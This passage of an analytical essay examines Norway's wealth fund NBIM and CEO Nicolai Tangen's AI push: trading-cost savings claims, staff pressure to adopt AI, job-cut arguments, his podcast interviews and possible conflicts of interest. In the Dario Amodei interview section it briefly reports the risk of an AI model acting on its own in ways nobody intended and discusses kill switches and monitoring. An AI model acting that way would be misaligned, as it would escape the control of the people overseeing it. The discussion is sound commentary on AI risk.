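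NBIM's survey has a further problem that these studies don't share. Tangen has told his employees that those who resist AI won't be promoted, and NBIM then asks them how much AI helps. Even if the answers are anonymous, people who have heard for three years that "it's AI that counts" know which answer the boss hopes for. Likewise, his statement that all 680 employees use AI daily shows that they comply, but it doesn't show that they benefit, though they may well.

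### What the trading-cost figures measure

Trading costs are a better test, because NBIM can compare the price at the start of a trade with the price at which it completes the trade. Tangen and his staff have given several figures for the savings, which measure different things. The conversions below assume ten kroner to the dollar.

| Published | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | "Several hundred million kroner" | Savings from the pilot project that predicts index changes |
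| August 2025 | Close to $100 million a year (1 billion kroner) | Savings already achieved with AI |
| August 2025 | $400 million a year (4 billion kroner) | A goal |
| Close-out report | 5.8 billion kroner, about 30 per cent | Estimated effect of all measures and of better market conditions, 2023–2025 |
| May 2026 | 4.8 billion kroner, 30 per cent | Effect of "a range of measures", with AI "a significant component", 2023–2025 |

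The 4.8 billion kroner is large enough to match NBIM's goal of 400 million dollars, but the goal was for savings from AI and the result covers much more. In its close-out report, NBIM also attributes the result to reorganising its equity trading teams, looking for ways to trade less, trading more in large blocks, working more closely with local brokers, and markets becoming easier to trade in. If AI was saving about 1 billion kroner a year in mid-2025, it accounted for roughly a fifth of the 4.8 billion. Its share may have grown by the end of that year, but no published figure shows by how much.

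The two totals also differ by a billion kroner, although both correspond to a cut of about 30 per cent. They may start from different years or cover different costs. A 30 per cent cut implies a starting cost of 16 billion kroner for Tangen's figure and 19 billion for the other, and either is close to what the fund pays in one year. Global Trading's *Norway’s sovereign wealth fund paid US$2 billion in transaction costs in 2024* puts commissions and taxes at 550 million dollars that year, and the cost of prices moving while the fund traded shares at 1.43 billion. Together these come to about 22 billion kroner at the exchange rate of the time. Each saving is therefore probably the difference between one year's costs and another's, not a sum over three years.

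The cost of price movements was about the same in 2024 as in 2023, even though the fund traded more. Either most of the 30 per cent fall came in 2025, or NBIM compares its costs with what the same amount of trading would have cost before.

AI's contribution would be too small to detect in the fund's overall results. The whole saving of 4.8 billion kroner is about 0.02 per cent of the fund, which trailed its benchmark by 0.28 percentage points in 2025, mainly because of property. A saving of that size is still worth having and would cover a lot of spending on software. Tangen said in March 2026 that NBIM had spent "millions" of kroner on AI and got back "billions", but he gave no exact amounts or period, so it's impossible to check the ratio.

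NBIM reorganised its trading teams in the same year that it started the AI pilot, so a before-and-after comparison can't show how much AI contributed. NBIM could measure this with an experiment in which the model advises on a random half of its orders and traders handle the other half alone, then compare the costs for orders of similar size in similar markets. With so many transactions, it would probably have a clear answer within months. For office work, it could give a new tool to some teams a few months before others and count finished cases and errors in both groups. It would have to do this with each new tool, since it no longer has any employees who work without AI.

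### The argument against job cuts

In an April 2026 Reuters interview, carried by RTÉ as *Norway wealth fund CEO warns just using AI for job cuts risks*, Tangen said he was surprised that some companies use AI only to cut costs. Employees "are not stupid", he said, and have no reason to help with a technology that will make them unemployed. He argued that companies should instead use AI to become more productive and win market share. He said this would speed up adoption and avoid a "total backlash" in society against something he considers very positive. A month earlier, he had advised company leaders not to set targets for job cuts because such targets create resistance.

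The first part of the argument is plausible, particularly at NBIM, where employees build their own AI tools. They know which parts of their work a machine could do, and a manager who wants that knowledge has to rely on their goodwill. There is also some evidence for the backlash. In May 2025 the head of the language-learning company Duolingo retreated from his plan for an "AI-first" company after angry reactions on social media, and said he was still hiring. Vanham's newsletter reported this alongside Tangen's advice to force people to use AI.

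The advice to aim for market share works for one company but not for all of them. If AI makes two competitors with 100 employees each 20 per cent more productive, and their market doesn't grow, they need 167 employees between them instead of 200. One company can keep everybody by taking customers from the other, which then has to lay off more. Both can keep all their staff only if the market grows by 20 per cent. The fund usually owns shares in both, so it gains little when one takes customers from the other. It gains when the market grows or when both companies cut costs, a large part of which are wages.

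Tangen might answer that AI makes products cheaper, so people buy more. This would fit his prediction to Børsen that AI could eventually push down inflation. Whether demand grows enough to save the jobs will depend on the industry. The drug maker Novo Nordisk, according to Semafor, went from 50 people drafting clinical reports to three, and it would need many more reports to keep 50 people writing them.

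NBIM can also avoid layoffs more easily than most employers, because it has no competitors for its one client and the money it manages has grown much faster than its staff. A company with flat sales and shareholders who want higher profits, often including NBIM itself, faces more pressure to cut jobs.

### Can he threaten staff and reassure them?

At Arendalsuka in August 2025, Tangen said that people who don't use AI will in the long run "lose their jobs to the other person who uses AI". He also said in that talk that NBIM was not using AI to fire people, so he evidently sees no contradiction between the two statements. The first sounds like the fear he warned employers about eight months later.

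The two statements are compatible because they concern different fears. Employees who expect to lose their jobs if they refuse AI have a reason to learn it, but those who expect to lose their jobs once AI can do them have a reason to keep quiet about what it can do. Tangen wants the first fear without the second, so staff must believe that those who adopt AI will be safe. Threats alone would get people to open the chatbot every day, but would be unlikely to make them volunteer that half of their work is now unnecessary.

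Tangen told the Storting in 2025 that he expected no further growth in the number of employees. NBIM had 676 employees that May and 680 a year later. It still fills vacancies, so this is a ceiling on staff numbers rather than the hiring freeze Vanham described. Digi.no's *Mannstungt i oljefondets KI-satsing* (2026) reports that a job in NBIM's AI team, advertised in January 2026, drew 119 applicants, 12 of them women. All ten members of the team are men, which Tangen called embarrassing.

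A headcount ceiling protects NBIM's current staff but hurts the people it would otherwise have hired. Tangen's appeal to "lift everybody up" doesn't cover them, and they can't slow the adoption of AI because they have no say in how the staff adopt it. If most companies did the same, AI could reduce employment without layoffs, and young people looking for a first job would notice it first.

The promise will be harder to keep inside NBIM as well. Tangen expects the number of staff to stay at around 700 while roles move from administration to investment, but some administrators who use AI every day, as he asks, will still not be suited to investment work.

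## The podcast interviews and how the fund came to be seen

On his podcast, *In Good Company*, Tangen has interviewed many of the people who build and sell AI. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) produces the podcast, and its staff, sometimes including portfolio managers, help prepare the interviews, though a Fortune headline called it a "fun side gig". On the podcast's home page, NBIM presents it as part of being transparent about its investments. NBIM wants listeners to learn about the companies the fund invests in, how their leaders think and what NBIM does as an owner.

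According to Prakash (2024), in *The CEO of Norway’s $1.6 trillion sovereign wealth fund has a fun*, Tangen opens each podcast interview with a company head by stating the size of the fund's stake. He explained the idea to the Wall Street Journal by saying "we own all these companies" and "we actually have access to these CEOs". The podcast had about 3 million total downloads by April 2024, and Prakash considered it far from well known.

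Tangen's questions range from friendly to awkward. He asked David Solomon, the head of Goldman Sachs, whether being a DJ made him a better leader, and soon afterwards asked whether one person should both run the bank and chair its board.

### The interview with Dario Amodei

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, visited Oslo for a podcast episode published in June 2024. The fund owned no shares in Anthropic, which was unlisted, but it did own shares in Anthropic's backers, Amazon and Google. The transcript, Norges Bank Investment Management's *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic* (2024), shows that Tangen spent about 13 of the 71 minutes on catastrophic risk, regulation and the race between countries. He spent about 8 on AI's benefits, productivity, inflation and who would make money.

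Tangen introduced Amodei as "a superstar in the AI world", but he also challenged him. When Amodei said that researchers understood perhaps 3 per cent of how AI models work, Tangen asked whether the models' complexity was growing faster than researchers' understanding of them. Amodei called that one of the biggest challenges in the field.

On catastrophic risk, Amodei distinguished between people misusing a model, for instance to make a biological weapon, and a model acting on its own in ways nobody intended. Tangen asked whether a test for misuse meant telling the model to invent a virus that would wipe out humanity. Amodei answered that a single question mattered less than whether the model could help someone through weeks of dangerous work. He said no model could do that yet, but both dangers might arise between 2025 and 2027. Tangen asked whether Anthropic would build in a "kill switch".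 Amodei talked instead about understanding what goes on inside the models, giving them values and monitoring how people use them.

The two then discussed whether AI companies can regulate themselves. Amodei described Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, under which the company tests for dangerous abilities whenever it builds a much larger model. He wanted other companies to adopt similar policies voluntarily. Once most of the industry agreed on what worked, legislators would force the remaining companies, perhaps 20 per cent, to do the same.

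Tangen asked about the danger of regulating too early. Amodei said Anthropic had written its policy only the previous September and had already run into questions it hadn't foreseen, such as whether certain tests on users were acceptable. A company can quickly correct its own policy, but a law with the same gaps might burden developers without protecting anyone, and so discredit regulation as a whole.

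This is a better argument for caution than Tangen's own comparison of America and Europe, because it explains how an early rule could fail. But if the dangers could arrive as early as 2025, legislators who wait for an industry consensus may act too late, an obvious weakness that Tangen didn't raise. He also didn't mention, in this part of the conversation, what NBIM had asked of companies ten months earlier in the 2023 AI view, including outside audits.

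Amodei sounded firmer about regulation when Tangen asked about the power of the companies. Tangen first asked what systemic risk they posed, and Amodei talked about sharing the benefits of AI with poorer countries. Tangen then pressed him on what would happen if companies became more powerful than governments. Amodei said that democratic governments "do need to step in" and set basic rules, because companies must ultimately answer to voters.

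He was just as persistent about inequality, asking five times, in different words, whether AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Amodei finally said that it would unless people were extremely deliberate about preventing it.

Tangen pressed equally hard for a figure on productivity but got a less useful answer. Amodei said he wasn't an economist, then speculated that medical advances might let people work ten years longer, which "could be" a sixth of the economy. Tangen restated this as "15%" and asked when it would happen. Amodei guessed a little over a decade and admitted he was pulling the numbers out of his hat. The arithmetic is also loose, since ten extra years would add about 22 per cent to a 45-year working life.

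Tangen revealed little of his own thinking. He did say "Totally" when Amodei suggested large productivity gains would push inflation down, and two years later he made a similar prediction to the Danish newspaper Børsen. He may well have believed it before he met Amodei. They also discussed Nvidia, which Tangen noted was worth 3 trillion dollars, nearly twice as much as the fund. Amodei said Nvidia's value rested on revenue from AI that hadn't arrived yet, and that everything could still end in a bust, though he was betting against that.

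### From regulating AI to adopting it

Tangen seems to have discussed many of the same topics with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in September 2023. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Sam Altman CEO of OpenAI* (2023) describes the interview as a conversation about how humans and AI can coexist. According to a short summary, Geeky Gadgets' *Interview with Sam Altman CEO of OpenAI*, Altman told Tangen that AI needs both self-regulation and government regulation, and that it could disrupt the global balance of power and dramatically increase productivity.

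Norges Bank Investment Management's episode with Brad Smith, *Vice Chair and President of Microsoft*, also opened with regulation. It probably dates from 2023. Ulf Sverdrup, then head of the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs, commented on Smith's answers. Few guests on the podcast have had an outside expert comment on what they said.

The podcast's guests in 2024 represented a wide range of interests. Norges Bank Investment Management's episode list for that year, *Podkast*, includes Satya Nadella of Microsoft on AI and the chip shortage, the investor Marc Andreessen on the global AI race and how to make money, and Margrethe Vestager, who enforced the EU's competition law against Apple, Google and Meta. In April, Tangen interviewed Elon Musk live on X about topics including the pace of AI breakthroughs and the difficulties of building Musk's AI company, xAI.

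Later episodes focused more on AI adoption. In 2025, Norges Bank Investment Management advertised its *Podkast* interview with Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, with the words "Why Companies Must Act Now". In 2026, Tangen spoke to Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. According to Norges Bank Investment Management, they discussed why large companies adopt AI more cautiously than start-ups and why Europe should "get in the game" instead of only regulating from the sidelines.

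On 21 October 2026, Tangen interviewed Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, about superintelligence, AI agents and why Europe is falling behind. Two days later, Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) released a shorter episode, "Europe's AI Regulation Problem", in which he discussed why he believes over-regulating AI could hold Europe back, according to the programme's description in NBIM's *HIGHLIGHTS*.

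That short episode is better evidence of Tangen's views than any of the interviews, because it belongs to a series of Friday wrap-ups in which he usually answers questions himself, mostly from Marthe Skaar, NBIM's head of communications. The belief about Europe is therefore his own, not Schmidt's, and it continues the change of emphasis in his newspaper interviews since 2024. But Skaar works for NBIM, so she is less likely than a reporter to ask which European rule he would drop.

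The shift is in emphasis, since Tangen still asks about dangers. NBIM advertised the Schmidt interview partly with the question of what worried Schmidt most. An episode in December 2026 with Scott Galloway, a professor at New York University, dealt partly with how AI could deepen loneliness. Producers write titles to attract listeners, so counting titles would be a poor way to measure what Tangen asks.

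### Three images in the press

Journalists have described Tangen and the fund in three different ways. In September 2023 the *Financial Times* presented the fund as a leader among large investors in stating views on AI. By 2026 Reuters was calling Tangen a "vocal supporter" of AI use. After his August 2026 speech about a market crash, he came across as an alarmist, and DW ran a headline saying that the fund "sounds alarm" on an AI bubble.

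These images mostly reflect what he was talking about at the time. They are also compatible, since a person can want rules for AI, use it every day and think AI shares are overpriced. But someone who reads only one of the articles may mistake one of these three views for his whole position.

Some reports also overstated what he said, as the Cyprus Mail did with his insult about companies that ignore AI and Fortune did with his remark about selling US technology shares. Tangen is partly responsible, because he likes vivid phrases and must know which part of a statement headlines will use.

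Those who reacted to his market warnings, including the campaign group Attac and the finance minister, mainly discussed what the fund should buy rather than how likely a crash is.

### Does ownership give him a conflict of interest?

Even if Tangen's enthusiasm for AI is sincere, there is reason to be wary of it, because the fund owns large stakes in the companies that sell AI. Technology makes up almost a third of its shares. The fund also owns shares in thousands of companies that could buy AI, and Tangen urges their leaders to adopt it. If they follow his advice, the sellers earn more. Those leaders have a motive to please him, because he runs the fund's voting on directors and executive pay. They might buy AI that their companies don't need, while the fund profits from the sales.

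The usual reply is that an investor with shares in nearly every company also bears the losses from bad purchases. Suppose a bank pays 100 kroner for an AI system that is worth only 30 to it and costs the supplier 40 to provide. The bank loses 70 and the supplier gains 60, so an investor who owns the same share of both loses money. The fund therefore does not benefit in the long run from AI that costs more to provide than it is worth.

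But the reply doesn't cover buyers who merely pay too much. If the same system is worth 60 to the bank, the bank still loses 40, but the supplier gains 60, so the investor profits overall. The reply also doesn't cover public agencies and private firms, because the fund owns only the seller in those cases. A hospital that took Tangen's advice, for example, would have to judge the price for itself.

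The fund might also gain for a while from useless AI purchases, if investors pushed up the suppliers' share prices before anyone knew whether the customers benefited. But it would struggle to keep that gain, because NBIM can't sell much of its technology holding while prices are high. Tangen has also described in public how the fund's AI shares could lose most of their value, which someone trying to talk them up would be unlikely to do. His advice to adopt AI may still be wrong, but he is probably not giving it to support share prices.

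It is harder to judge how much company leaders want to please Tangen. The fund can rarely win a shareholder vote alone, but Tangen says its stakes give him access to chief executives. In June 2026 he told boards to replace chief executives who haven't understood AI. Any who heard this have good reason to sound enthusiastic about AI when talking to him, whatever their companies do afterwards.

This could distort what companies buy and also what Tangen learns, including the "red alert" among chief executives that he reported to parliament. In a November 2026 wrap-up listed in Norges Bank Investment Management's (NBIM's) *In Good Company with Nicolai Tangen*, he discussed why AI is "front of mind" for the American business leaders he had met. They may be telling him what they think, but they also know his views, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same words from people who don't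 need his vote. NBIM's staff survey on productivity has a similar problem.

Anthropic has several overlapping relationships with the fund. NBIM is a customer, because its employees build tools with Claude, and Amodei has been Tangen's guest. The fund may also become a shareholder, since Tangen and Skaar discussed in another November wrap-up what happens inside the fund before a large stock market listing "like Anthropic's". Musk's xAI is a similar case, since Tangen has said the fund would probably buy shares in its owner, SpaceX. There is no sign that an interview influenced a purchase or an investment decision. Tangen could still make the podcast more informative by mentioning, along with the fund's stake, whether NBIM buys the guest's products and whether a listing is coming.

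### How the images compare with what NBIM does

Of the three images, the supporter of AI use fits NBIM's conduct best, since NBIM requires its own staff to use AI.

"Alarmist" is the description that fits Tangen worst, at least for anyone who takes an alarm as a signal to sell. NBIM has not moved out of AI shares on any large scale in response to his warnings, so a private investor who sold after reading about his speech would be doing the opposite of what the fund does. Tangen and the central bank governor also advised against capping the largest companies in the benchmark index. He is preparing Norwegians to stay invested through a crash.

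The fund's reputation as a leader on responsible AI is harder to check, because NBIM's figure for company meetings about governance or sustainability combines AI with subjects such as climate and human rights. A count of the meetings about AI, with examples of what companies changed afterwards, would be better evidence.

NBIM's votes would be a stronger test of whether Tangen meant his 2023 warning to boards, and the clearest sign would be votes against directors for neglecting AI risks. Votes on shareholder proposals about AI also matter, but they are harder to interpret because an investor can support a proposal's aim and still reject it for being badly drafted or too detailed. Interpreting them would require reading NBIM's reasons and comparing its votes with those of other large investors on the same proposals.

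### What would show that he changed anyone's mind?

No published survey or study seems to have examined whether Tangen's statements have changed how people see AI or the fund's position on it. Journalists' descriptions of him and the podcast's download figures don't show what readers and listeners believed beforehand.

Researchers could ask company directors whether they know what NBIM expects of them on AI, and whether they learned it from a document, a meeting or the news. If most of them remembered the insult but not the request for outside audits, Tangen's style would be obscuring NBIM's message. Researchers could also check annual reports for citations of NBIM's 2023 AI view, similar to Amazon's citation of NBIM's paper on executive pay. Such citations would suggest that companies take the view seriously.

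To see whether the market warnings affect opinion, pollsters could ask Norwegians how far they expect the fund to fall in a bad year, and whether politicians should sell shares afterwards. They would need to ask before and after a speech, and include people who hadn't heard of it, because news about AI shares also changes expectations. Even then, people may answer calmly while prices are high and feel differently once the fund has lost a third of its value.
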